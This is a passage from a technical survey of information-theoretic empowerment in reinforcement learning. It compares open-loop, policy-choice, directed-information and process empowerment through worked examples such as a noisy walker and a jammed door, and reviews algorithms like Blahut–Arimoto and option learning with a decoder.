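The second row is ordinary open-loop empowerment, since its two terms add up to I(A₁,A₂;S₂). The rows for independent actions can miss effects that depend on the combination of actions. Suppose a button toggles a light, and at each step the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to press it. The first row gives zero because neither decision alone reveals whether the light ends up on, while the second row gives one bit because the two decisions together determine it.

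Capdepuy calls a channel "non-interleaved" if its output comes only after the last action, and "interleaved" if its output includes the states in between. These correspond to an endpoint measure and a path measure. Massey's sum is the path version. For n steps, the endpoint version is

Σ I(Aₜ ; Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

This measures how much information each action gives about the final state Sₙ, given everything that happened before the action. Massey's sum can be written the same way, with all the remaining states Sₜ, …, Sₙ in place of Sₙ. In both versions, closed-loop empowerment is the maximum value of the sum over all rules for choosing each action from the history so far.

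### The order of the four measures

There are now four candidates for the empowerment of an agent over n steps, and they always come in the same order:

open-loop ≤ policy-choice ≤ directed information to the endpoint ≤ directed information to the path

To see why the second inequality holds, suppose the agent draws a deterministic policy at random and follows it, while an observer learns the history one item at a time. At each stage, we measure the mutual information between the policy and the final state, given what the observer has learned so far. Before the observer learns anything, this is the ordinary mutual information between the two. At the end it is zero, because the observer has seen the final state. Learning an action lowers it by exactly that action's term in the endpoint sum. Learning a state never lowers it, because the world produces each state from the history and the latest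 action, so the state contains no further information about the policy. Since only actions lower the mutual information, its starting value can't exceed the sum of their terms.

The last inequality holds because an action gives at least as much information about all the remaining states together as about the last one alone.

The walker from the earlier sections, whose two moves each go the wrong way with probability 0.2, has a different value on each measure:

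| Measure | The walker's value |
|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.46 bits |
| Policy-choice | 0.49 bits |
| Directed information to the endpoint | 0.52 bits |
| Directed information to the path | 0.56 bits |

The walker reaches 0.52 bits by making its first move left or right equally often. If that move works, the walker continues in the same direction about three times in four. If the move fails, the walker always heads back toward 0. It reaches 0.56 bits by tossing a fair coin for each move.

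The path version can also be interpreted as a message about the agent's policy. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* shows that a channel with feedback is equivalent to a channel without feedback whose input is a whole policy. If a receiver sees every state on the path, the information that the path carries about the policy equals Massey's sum. Path directed information is therefore policy-choice empowerment with the whole path as its output. The endpoint version has no such interpretation, because it can exceed the most information that the final state alone could carry about the agent's choice of policy.

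### A door that is jammed half the time

An agent walks up to a door, sees whether it is jammed, and then either pushes or waits. The door is jammed half the time, and the agent can't see whether it is jammed from where it starts. The agent ends up inside if it pushes and the door isn't jammed, and outside otherwise. The final state records only whether the agent is inside or outside.

An agent that decides in advance has two useful sequences. "Wait" always leaves it outside, while "push" takes it inside half the time. The optimal probability of choosing "push" is 0.4, so the agent ends up inside 20 percent of the time. The entropy of the final state is then 0.72 bits. Knowing the chosen sequence leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty on average, because "push" leaves one bit and "wait" leaves none. The open-loop empowerment is the difference, 0.32 bits.

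Policy-choice empowerment is also 0.32 bits. A policy can specify what to do at a jammed door, but that doesn't change where the agent ends up, so every policy has the same effect as either "push" or "wait".

The walk to the door contributes nothing to the directed information to the endpoint. The second action contributes one bit if the door is free and the agent chooses evenly, and zero if the door is jammed. The average is 0.5 bits. The path version gives the same result because the agent cannot influence the intermediate state.

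| Measure | Value for the jammed door |
|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.32 bits |
| Policy-choice | 0.32 bits |
| Directed information to the endpoint | 0.5 bits |
| Directed information to the path | 0.5 bits |

The extra 0.18 bits come from assuming that the receiver knows the state of the door. Someone who sees only that the agent is outside can't tell whether it chose to wait or found the door jammed, but knowing the door's state rules out one of these explanations. Feedback contributes nothing to the gain, since an agent that never looked at the door and tossed a coin to decide whether to push would also score 0.5 bits.

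The door example is also a counterexample to Capdepuy's remark that the formula for closed-loop action sequences covers the other three uses as special cases. For the agent that tosses a coin without looking, the closed-loop endpoint formula gives 0.5 bits, but the mutual information between its actions and the final state is 0.31 bits. The path version doesn't have this problem, because Massey's sum always equals the mutual information for an agent without feedback.

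The right value depends on what the agent remembers. It can send itself 0.5 bits if it remembers that the door was free, but only 0.32 bits if its only future observation is a reading at the end.

The same door illustrates the conservation law. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to push a free door, and always waits at a jammed one. Its actions and the states then share 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 bits are its influence on the outcome and 0.31 bits are its reaction to the door. If it instead pushes every free door and waits at every jammed one, pushing coincides exactly with ending up inside, and the mutual information rises to one bit. That bit is entirely reaction, because the state of the door now determines both the action and the outcome.

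### A recursion for the path measure

In a world that the agent sees completely, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Path directed information can then be computed recursively, without listing sequences or policies.

Each term of Massey's sum is the uncertainty about the next state given the earlier states, minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known as well. In such a world, the second uncertainty depends only on the current state and action. The first is greatest when states before the current one don't help predict the next, as happens when the agent chooses its action from the current state and the number of steps left. For any policy with a longer memory, there is a policy without it that takes each action in each state at each step as often as the original does, and has at least as much directed information, so the agent can ignore how it got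 to its current state.

Each step then contributes I(A;S′|s), the mutual information between the action and the next state S′, given the current state s. With Vₖ(s) for the path value of state s with k steps left, and V₀ = 0,

Vₖ(s) = max over p(a|s) of [ I(A;S′|s) + Σ p(s′|s) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, the standard form in planning problems. It sets the value of a state equal to an immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The reward here is the information the agent can send in one step. The maximization balances sending information now against reaching states from which the agent can send more later.

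The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves each step if we add the expected value of the state each action leads to, in nats, to that action's divergence d(a) before the exponential update. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, each state needs ten small optimizations over five probabilities, instead of one over almost ten million action sequences.

For the river crossing of the last section, the recursion can be solved by hand. On the far bank the agent can enter any of eight rooms, so the value there is 3 bits. In front of a pair of stones, the agent steps on the sound one with probability p and into the water otherwise. This sends h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If V is the value beyond the pair, the value in front of it is the maximum of h(p) + pV, which works out to log₂(1 + 2^V). With one pair the value is log₂ 9, and each further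 pair adds one to the number inside the logarithm. For n pairs,

V = log₂(8 + n)

That is 3.46 bits for three pairs and 4.17 for ten, while policy-choice empowerment stayed at 3.17. The path measure counts each place where the agent could step into the water as a separate outcome, while the endpoint measure counts them all as one because the agent ends up wet in every case.

The endpoint measures have no recursion of this kind. Suppose an agent first chooses one of two corridors and then one of two doors at the end. In one building the four doors lead to four different rooms, while in another both corridors lead to the same two rooms. The endpoint value from inside either corridor is one bit in both buildings, but from the entrance it is two bits in the first building and one in the second. No formula that uses only the corridors' values and the information sent by the first choice can give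 both answers, because the value from the entrance also depends on whether the corridors lead to the same rooms. The path value is two bits in both buildings, since the route is part of the outcome.

Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) derived the first Bellman equation for directed information in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*. They began with the flow from states to actions because they wanted to know how much information an agent must process to earn a given reward. They treated the flow from actions to states as the dual problem, and described an agent that maximizes it as preparing for any possible target. The two recursions have the same structure, except that the reward for the flow from states to actions is the information the new state carries about the action taken in response.

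### Plasticity, the flow from observations to actions

Abel and colleagues use the term "plasticity" for the flow from observations to actions. It measures how much an agent's behavior responds to what it observes. In their account, an agent and its environment are both rules that turn a history into the next symbol, so either can play the other's role. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

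They wanted to measure both flows over any stretch of an agent's life, but Massey's sum requires two sequences of equal length that begin at the first step. Their generalized directed information runs from actions in steps a to b to observations in steps c to d:

Σ I(Aₐ, …, A_min(b,i) ; Sᵢ | A₁, …, Aₐ₋₁, S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = max(a,c) to d

The sum includes only observations that follow at least one action in the chosen stretch. It also conditions on everything before that stretch, because an earlier action may have caused both a later action and a later observation, which would then correlate without either influencing the other. The conservation law still holds in this form.

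The law implies a trade-off between empowerment and plasticity. For one agent in one environment, the two flows over the same stretches of time add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed the capacity of the symbols exchanged. If the agent chooses between two actions ten times, empowerment and plasticity together are at most ten bits. (The published bound counts one symbol too few in each stretch, so for a single step it wrongly allows no flow.) Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light is random, so the mouse can learn the most there. In the room at the other end, the mouse has the most influence but nothing to learn, because the lever completely controls the light.

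The trade-off matters only near the upper bound. An agent that always waits has neither influence nor plasticity, and it could increase both. The bound applies to what a particular agent does, whereas empowerment in the original sense is a maximum over all the agents that could be in its place, so one agent might achieve that maximum and another the highest plasticity. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity by this definition, however carefully it watches, because its observations could not have been different.

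Abel and colleagues also state that their formula reduces to the original 2005 measure for agents that act open loop. Their proof equates the information in the last observation with the information in all the observations, so the statement is true for a single step but not in general. For the walker, their formula gives 0.56 bits with open-loop agents, and the original measure gives 0.46.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes agents built to maximize plasticity, using a recursion modeled on an earlier one for empowerment. In a world with two states and two actions, where the agent has much more influence in one state than in the other, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity. Its empowerment was zero because it was deterministic, so the agent's actions sent no information. The policy that maximized empowerment there chose at random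 in both states. In a larger grid world, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action moved it to a random cell. The plasticity maximizer went to the random room. Lucas and Precup note that their recursion does not match directed information exactly, since policies with the same value under the recursion sometimes differed in total plasticity.

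### Influence without attainment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses path directed information to measure how much influence a robot leaves to the person it assists. The person has one of several possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. The measure is closed-loop because people watch what happens as they act. It counts the whole path to get the largest estimate of influence, since the policies considered include fixed sequences and the path includes the final state. It resembles process empowerment, the 2025 formula that counts intermediate states as part of the source.

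Even this generous measure is a poor guide to whether people can get what they want. In one example, a person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. The robot can either unlock the rooms or connect a board of seven switches that have no bearing on which rooms the person can enter. With the board, the person can flip any switch or wait at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths and the empowerment is 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps or stay outside throughout, so there are 13 paths and the empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore connect the board and leave the rooms locked.

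Counting only final states would not change that choice. Three steps can bring the board into 64 different settings (6 bits), while the person can end up in only five places if the rooms are unlocked (2.32 bits). The problem is that empowerment gives equal weight to all distinguishable outcomes, whether or not anyone cares about them.

In the second example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90 percent of the time and otherwise delivers neither. An observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person had. If the connections are swapped, so that the interface delivers the other goal 90 percent of the time, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the capacity of a channel doesn't depend on which input leads to which output.

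A person who can reliably achieve any one of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment, because the path identifies which goal they pursued. A goal can affect the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than the directed information from those actions, which can't exceed empowerment. But 9 bits of empowerment don't guarantee that the person can achieve any of those goals.

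The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 50 states. In each state, the person chooses once among eight actions. There are five possible outcomes, and each is a possible goal for the person. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and an observer learned 0.497 bits about the person's goal. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8 percent of the worlds. These conditions favor agreement because every outcome is one that someone might want and no connections are swapped.

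## Process empowerment: counting intermediate states as part of the source

Directed information to the endpoint leaves out noise and copying, but it has no recursion, and the usual way of computing a capacity does not apply to it. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed a closed-loop measure that is easier to compute. For n steps it is

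Eₙ(process) = max over policies of I(A₁, S₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ ; Sₙ)

Process empowerment is the maximum information that the whole history, meaning every action and intermediate state, can carry about the final state. The maximum is over all rules, including random ones, for choosing each action from the history so far. Open-loop empowerment counts only the information that the actions carry about the final state.

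The two measures are equal when the horizon is one step, because there are no intermediate states. They are also equal in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the actions determine every intermediate state.

The source in the formula for process empowerment is the history that results when an agent follows a policy, including whatever the world did by chance. The formula therefore doesn't match how Tiomkin and colleagues describe the measure, as control through the choice of whole policies, or how *Scaling Empowered Agents* cites it, as the capacity of a channel from closed-loop policies to outcomes.

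### A fixed channel with a changing source

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a table of output probabilities that stays the same while the search changes how often the sender uses each input. Process empowerment has such a table because, once the full history is known, including the last action, the final state depends only on chance in the last step, which no policy can alter. Policies change only how often each history occurs.

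Directed information to the endpoint has no fixed table of probabilities. Its first term is the information that the first action carries about the final state, and the probability of each final state after that action depends on what the agent does next. Whenever the search changes a later choice, it also changes the table for earlier choices.

In a world that the agent sees completely, the final state depends only on the state just before it and the last action. The formula then reduces to

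Eₙ(process) = max over policies of [ H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ) ]

The second term is the average noise in the last step, so noise in earlier steps isn't subtracted. Process empowerment is therefore high wherever the final state is hard to predict at the start but easy to predict one step before the end.

For the walker whose two moves each go wrong with probability 0.2, the three final cells can be made equally likely, which gives log₂ 3 − 0.72 = 0.86 bits. The four measures in the last section ranged from 0.46 to 0.56 bits.

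### The alternating Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Tiomkin and colleagues adapt Blahut–Arimoto by giving each decision its own update. The algorithm uses a reverse channel q, the probability that someone who sees only the final state should assign to each possible history.

1. Start with a random policy for every step.
2. Compute q from the current policies with Bayes' rule.
3. For each history h that may come before a decision, and each action a available there, compute a score F(h,a) + P(h,a). Set the probability of each action in proportion to the exponential of its score.
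4. Return to step 2, and stop when the policies hardly change.

P is the past term, the expected value of ln q(h,a | Sₙ). It is high if the final state tends to reveal that the agent came through h and then chose a. F is the future term. With "rest" for all the actions and intermediate states still to come, it is the expected value of

ln [ q(rest | h, a, Sₙ) / p(rest | h, a) ]

It measures how much information the rest of the history will share with the final state. An action scores well if it leaves a lot undecided and its effect remains visible at the end. Tiomkin and colleagues interpret the two terms as good control over the future and good predictability of the final state from the past.

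The jammed-door example from the last section can be worked through by hand. Suppose the agent starts by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to push, whatever it sees. Someone who later sees the agent inside knows that the door was free and that the agent pushed, so q is 1 for that history. If the agent is outside, three histories are equally likely, and q is 1/3 for each. This is the agent's last decision, so the future term is zero. At a free door the score is ln 1 for pushing and ln 1/3 for waiting, so the probability of pushing rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the information grows from 0.81 bits to 0.95. The next two rounds raise the probability to 5/6 and 7/8, and the information to 0.98 and 0.99 bits. In the limit the agent pushes every free door and the value is 1 bit.

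The method builds on *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (Naiss and Permuter, 2010), which maximizes directed information to the whole path. Naiss and Permuter proved that their algorithm reaches the global maximum if each round updates the last decision first and works backwards, since the best choice at one decision depends on the later ones. The same argument covers process empowerment, because the probability of a history is a product of the agent's choice probabilities and fixed probabilities set by the world. Tiomkin and colleagues allow updates in any order and suggest running them in parallel to save time. Parallel updates use outdated versions of the later policies, so the backward proof doesn't extend to them. Tiomkin and colleagues also call the solution unique, but sometimes different policies reach the same maximum value.

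The computation required still grows exponentially with the horizon. Naiss and Permuter count about n²(|A||S|)ⁿ operations per round for their algorithm, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and observations. This growth is avoidable in a fully visible world, because both terms of the short formula depend only on how often the agent is in each state at each step and how often it takes each action there. A standard convex optimizer can search over those frequencies, whose number grows only linearly with the horizon.

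### A coin that stays where it lands

Suppose an agent's actions have no effect, and a fair coin lands during the first of two steps and stays in view. The intermediate state shows which side landed up, and the final state is that same side, so process empowerment is 1 bit. Open-loop empowerment, policy-choice empowerment and both versions of directed information are all zero.

Replacing the coin with an eight-slot wheel would give a value of 3 bits, and larger wheels would increase it without limit. But the random outcome has to persist. If the coin is tossed again at every step, the history gives no information about the final toss, and the value is zero.

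An agent guided by process empowerment could wrongly choose a room where it has no control over one where it does. In one room, it can switch on any one of four lights, which gives 2 bits on every endpoint measure. In the other, the controls are disconnected and an eight-slot wheel is about to spin and stop. Process empowerment is higher in the room with the wheel, at 3 bits compared with 2. Once the wheel has stopped, that room's score drops to zero because the starting state now includes the result.

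The jammed door also scores 1 bit, under a policy that leaves the agent no choice. The agent pushes whenever the door is free, so whether it ends up inside depends entirely on the door.

| Measure | Persistent coin | Jammed door |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Policy-choice | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Directed information to the endpoint | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Directed information to the path | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
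| Process empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the extra bits come from. It adds up what each new item in the history reveals about the final state, given the items before it:

I(A₁, S₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ) = Σ I(Aₜ ; Sₙ | everything before Aₜ) + Σ I(Sₜ ; Sₙ | everything before Sₜ)

The first sum runs over all n actions and is the directed information to the endpoint. The second runs over the n − 1 intermediate states and is the excess. The excess is never negative, so process empowerment is never below the endpoint version of directed information. It is zero in a deterministic world, where earlier states and actions determine each state. The excess includes noise that persists on its own, like the coin, and noise that the agent preserves, for example by pressing a button to record a toss.

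In the jammed-door example, when the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, its action contributes 0.5 bits. Maximizing the total information from the action and the door's state lowers the action's contribution to zero, because the agent then pushes every free door and the full bit comes from the door's state.

Process empowerment can be higher or lower than the path version of directed information. It is higher for the coin but lower for the river crossing with three pairs of stones, where it is 3.17 bits and the path version is 3.46 bits.

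Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, had already found the same two sums in a learning algorithm by Gregor and colleagues that treats each whole trajectory as an option. That algorithm rewards the agent only for the action part. The other part comes from the world's own transitions. Kwon calls its omission a bias and adds it back. This correction is right for measuring the information between trajectory and final state, but the uncorrected reward is better for measuring influence, because with accurate estimates its average is the directed information to the endpoint.

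### The purer version

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise, which they accept in order to have an algorithm. A "more puristic version" would remove the intermediate states from inside the logarithm but keep them in the averaging, so that the agent could still react. They say this version does not immediately offer a convergent Blahut–Arimoto-type algorithm, and they leave finding one to future work.

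The purer version, taken literally, is the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final state, for an agent that may react. An agent can raise this quantity by copying what it observes into its actions, so the persistent coin and the jammed door both score 1 bit again.

The probability inside the logarithm could also be read as describing what would happen if someone set the actions from outside, as in the original definition of empowerment. Under this reading the coin scores zero, but the expression is no longer a mutual information. Tiomkin and colleagues' description does not make clear which reading they intend.

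Copying doesn't raise directed information to the endpoint, but that measure lacks a fixed channel. The path version has a fixed channel, and Naiss and Permuter's algorithm can compute it. They tested the algorithm on the trapdoor channel, a box that holds one bit, takes in a second and releases one of the two at random. Runs of up to twelve steps gave an estimate of 0.6942 bits per step with feedback, matching the exact value to four decimal places. So an algorithm existed in 2010 for a closed-loop measure that doesn't count noise, though the measure counts intermediate states as well as the endpoint.

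### Windy Bridge

Tiomkin and colleagues tested process empowerment in three small simulated worlds. In Windy Bridge, a robot on a grid starts in a narrow strip on the left. A bridge three steps long, with water on both sides, connects the strip to a large open area on the right. The robot can move in four directions, but with probability α the wind moves it to a random neighboring cell instead. Once the robot is in the water, it can no longer do anything, so its empowerment is zero.

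At α = 0.3, open-loop empowerment is moderate on the left, falls toward the middle of the bridge and rises again only beyond it. Most fixed action sequences that start on the left finish in the water, so a robot that always moves toward higher empowerment stays where it is. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so the same robot would cross if it used this measure. Process empowerment averages 2.49 nats (3.59 bits) over all cells, equivalent to a choice among about 12 perfectly reliable outcomes. Without noise, the two measures have the same average. As noise grows, both averages fall and the gap between them widens.

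Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, which lets the robot correct for the wind. But process empowerment differs from the open-loop measure in two ways, since it lets the agent react and also counts the intermediate states. The walker with two noisy moves shows how much the second difference can matter:

| Chance of a wrong move | Open-loop | Policy-choice | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
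| 0 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.80 bits | 0.89 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.46 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.22 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.70 bits |

As in the curves for Windy Bridge, the open-loop and process columns start together and both fall as the noise increases, while the gap between them grows. Yet reacting never adds more than 0.09 bits to policy-choice empowerment here, and it adds almost nothing at a noise level of 0.3. At 0.1 and 0.2, the walker reaches the full process value with fixed sequences, so feedback does not explain the gap there. A widening gap on the bridge is therefore weak evidence that feedback is becoming more valuable.

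The shape of the landscape is better evidence. In the river crossing, the open-loop value falls toward zero as the river widens. Process empowerment there equals policy-choice empowerment, because the agent can make all nine final states equally likely by its own choice and the last step has no noise. Open-loop empowerment can therefore be low before a dangerous passage with a good region beyond it, even when noise adds nothing to the closed-loop value. Tiomkin and colleagues compared only open-loop and process empowerment, so it is unknown how much of the rise across the windy bridge would remain under policy-choice empowerment.

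The wind is also equally strong everywhere. At α = 0.3, a move in open space goes as intended with probability 0.775, and the noise in the last step lowers the measure by 0.78 nats wherever the robot is. Differences in the measure between open cells therefore depend only on how evenly the robot could spread its final positions, which is close to counting the cells within reach. This may explain why the measure is a sensible guide here even though it counts noise. A world with calm and stormy regions, or with a wheel like the one above, would be a harder test.

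### Hallway and Race

In the other two worlds, the agent has a velocity as well as a position, and its actions change only the velocity. A default controller, which Tiomkin and colleagues call an oracle, can solve a simpler version of the task. At each step, the agent moves to a random one of its eight neighboring cells with probability α. Otherwise, with probability ζ it takes the action that most increases its empowerment, and the rest of the time it follows the controller. Tiomkin and colleagues asked whether empowerment could protect the controller's plan from disturbances the controller was not designed for, an effect they call "empowerment cushioning".

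In Hallway, the controller always steers to the right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle stands in the middle of the room. Without noise, an agent that follows only the controller gets caught in the horseshoe a third of the time. Tiomkin and colleagues set the horizon parameter T to 3, which in their numbering means four actions. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment steer the agent around the obstacle, because the agent has fewer options inside the horseshoe. From α = 0.2, only process empowerment still does. Averaged over all states, process empowerment also stays high over a wider range of α and ζ than open-loop empowerment.

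In Race, the controller normally drives the agent around a circular track, but in a few cells it steers the agent off it, which is fatal. Process empowerment keeps the agent on the track both without noise and at α = 0.25. Open-loop empowerment works without noise but fails almost completely at α = 0.25.

These results are about where the agent goes, so inflated values don't undermine them directly. The evidence is still thin, because it consists of example paths without success rates over repeated runs. It also doesn't show which of the two changes helped. Whether the agent's action or the controller's takes effect at each step is random, and the result lasts because it changes the velocity. Process empowerment counts that lasting difference as influence too. To separate the two changes, someone could run Hallway again with the process formula restricted to fixed sequences, and once more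 with policy-choice empowerment.

Tiomkin and colleagues expect reactive probes to matter most when several agents interact, because agents respond to each other's moves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Tiomkin, Polani and two other researchers, cites the cushioning result as a reason to study such motivations. But it computes open-loop empowerment, with each agent treating the others' actions as noise.

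## Estimating closed-loop empowerment by learning options

Exact methods need a table with the probability of each outcome under each policy. The walker's table has three outcomes, but no table could list every image a robot's camera might capture. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, note that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves small discrete problems but does not readily scale to large or continuous ones. The number of policies also grows quickly with the horizon, which adds to the difficulty.

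Researchers therefore have the agent learn a limited number of options, which are policies with a rule for when they end. A second program, the decoder, uses the final state to predict which option the agent followed. The more accurate these predictions are, the more information the final state contains about the choice of option.

### Why a decoder gives a lower bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so the information that an option Ω sends to the final state S equals the information that S gives about Ω:

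I(Ω;S) = average of log₂ [ p(Ω|S) / p(Ω) ]

The agent knows p(Ω) because it draws the option itself. The difficult part is p(Ω|S), since Bayes' rule requires the probability of that final state under every option. Gregor and colleagues replace it with the decoder's probability q(Ω|S):

I(Ω;S) ≥ average of log₂ [ q(Ω|S) / p(Ω) ]

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's, so it is zero only if the decoder is perfect. Gregor and colleagues took this bound from Mohamed and Rezende, who applied it to fixed action sequences in 2015.

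Suppose an agent has two equally likely options, each of which leads to its own room 80 percent of the time and otherwise to the other room. The true information is 0.28 bits. A decoder that assigns 80 percent probability to its guess gives exactly that value. If it makes the same guesses but assigns them 95 percent probability, the estimate falls to 0.08 bits. At 99 percent, it falls to −0.34 bits, a valid but useless lower bound.

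Even with a perfect decoder, the estimate covers only the options the agent has learned. If the agent has never learned to open a door, the estimate leaves out the rooms behind it. Gregor and colleagues think this is right, because an ability is useless to an agent that can't learn to use it. The bound also applies only to the true average, so an estimate from a limited number of trials can be too high.

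Many methods draw every option equally often, which can lower the empowerment estimate if there are few options. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic world, the information between an agent's goal and its endpoint never exceeds open-loop empowerment and can be smaller. For example, if an agent has three equally likely goals and two actions that lead to different states, it does best by assigning two goals to one action and the third to the other. This gives 0.92 bits of information, while open-loop empowerment is 1 bit. Ji and colleagues show that a uniform choice doesn't lower the estimate if the options form a continuous range, because the agent can then assign any share of that range to a behavior.

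### The algorithm with explicit options

The first algorithm of Gregor and colleagues trains the options and the decoder together:

1. The agent draws an option from p(Ω) in its current state.
2. It follows that option's policy until the option ends.
3. The decoder compares the starting and final states and gives a probability q to the option the agent followed. Training then raises that probability.
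4. The agent receives the reward log q − log p.
5. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, adjusts the policy to earn more. It also makes options with high rewards more frequent. The next option starts where the last one ended.

An option gets a low reward if it ends where other options also end, so training pushes the options to end in different states. The average reward is the lower bound on the information, and the algorithm keeps a running estimate of this average for each starting state.

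Gregor and colleagues tested this with 30 equally likely options in a grid world where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. After each step, the agent had a 20 percent chance of being pushed in a random direction. It learned options that led to different small regions of the grid. With 30 options, the reward can't exceed log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

The algorithm worked with a simple linear model but failed with neural networks, because the reward kept changing while the policy was learning. It helped to hold the reward fixed for a while and then the policy, but training remained unreliable with a continuous range of options.

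It also discouraged exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) restates an argument that shows why. In a familiar state, the decoder can identify the option with certainty, so the agent's reward is log N, where N is the number of options. In a new state, the decoder can only assign every option the same probability, so the reward is zero.

### The "dangerous" grid

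Gregor and colleagues designed a second grid to show what goes wrong with open-loop empowerment. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in color like a chessboard's. On one color, only left and right are safe, and on the other, only up and down. Any other choice, including staying put, sends the agent to a trap in the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which color it is on.

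They computed the exact open-loop empowerment at every location for sequences of one to six actions. It was low inside the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. But an agent that learned options that reacted to its position could reach different parts of the square safely. The evidence for this is a picture of the learned options, with no exact closed-loop values to compare with the open-loop ones.

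In the square, the number of reachable cells grows roughly quadratically with the option length until the walls limit it. Gregor and colleagues write that closed-loop empowerment itself would "grow quadratically with the option length", but empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so doubling the length adds only about 2 bits. On the infinite grid from the first section, going from five steps to ten increases the reachable cells from 61 to 221, but raises empowerment only from 5.93 bits to 7.79.

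### The algorithm with implicit options

The second algorithm has no list of options. The agent simply acts, and each trajectory serves as an option. A policy p gives the probability of the next action from the history so far. The decoder q sees the same history and also the final observation, and predicts the same action. The reward for a trajectory is

Σ log [ q(aₜ | history, final observation) / p(aₜ | history) ]

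An action earns a high reward if knowing the outcome makes the action much easier to predict. The decoder can learn from any trajectory, even a random one, because the agent always knows which actions it took. This made training with neural networks much easier, and a preset number of options no longer limited the estimate.

Gregor and colleagues reported these estimates, here converted to bits:

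| World | Actions | Estimate | Equivalent number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 cells | 25 | 8.7 bits | 403 |
| Three-dimensional scene, seen as images | 12 | 7.8 bits | 221 |
| Three movable blocks, 6 × 6 cells | 15 | 10.2 bits | about 1,200 |
| Two handwritten digits | 10 | 6.6 bits | 99.5 |

In the world of digits, the agent can raise or lower either digit by one, but it sees a random handwritten example of each digit. There are 100 pairs of digits and 3.6 billion possible pairs of images. The estimate is almost exactly log₂ 100, so the algorithm counted the digits the agent controlled and not the handwriting. Adding two randomly moving objects to the four rooms also left the estimate there unchanged. In a smaller version of the four rooms, agents that had first practised without a task later learned faster to collect a reward.

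Gregor and colleagues then compared open-loop and closed-loop agents in grids where random pushes follow the agent's steps. The results are effective numbers of reachable states:

| Grid | Size | Option length | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
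| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

They built the open-loop agent from the same algorithm but gave its network only the starting and final states, so it couldn't react to anything on the way. Both columns are therefore learned estimates, and either agent may have missed better behavior. In the largest grid, the difference is 3.3 bits. Noise lowers empowerment even for the agent that reacts, since the effective number of states in that grid was 403 without noise.

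### What the implicit algorithm measures in a noisy world

If the decoder is perfect, the average reward for action Aₜ is I(Aₜ;Sₙ | history), the information the action gives about the final state when everything before the action is known. Over all actions, these average rewards add up to the directed information to the endpoint, which can exceed policy-choice empowerment in a noisy world. At the jammed door from the earlier sections, the implicit algorithm can therefore reach 0.5 bits, while the explicit one can reach at most 0.32 bits because its decoder isn't given information about whether the door was free.

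The open-loop value for the door is also 0.32 bits. A comparison like the one in the grids would therefore show a benefit from reacting even though reacting adds nothing there. For the walker whose moves go wrong one time in five, it would show an increase from 0.46 to 0.52 bits, only half of which comes from reacting. The closed-loop column for the grids apparently comes from the implicit algorithm too, so some of the difference there may also be due to the algorithm rather than to reacting. A test with explicit options in the same grids would show how much.

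Kwon considered the same reward too low and added the part that comes from the world's own transitions:

Σ log [ p(next state | history, action, final state) / p(next state | history, action) ]

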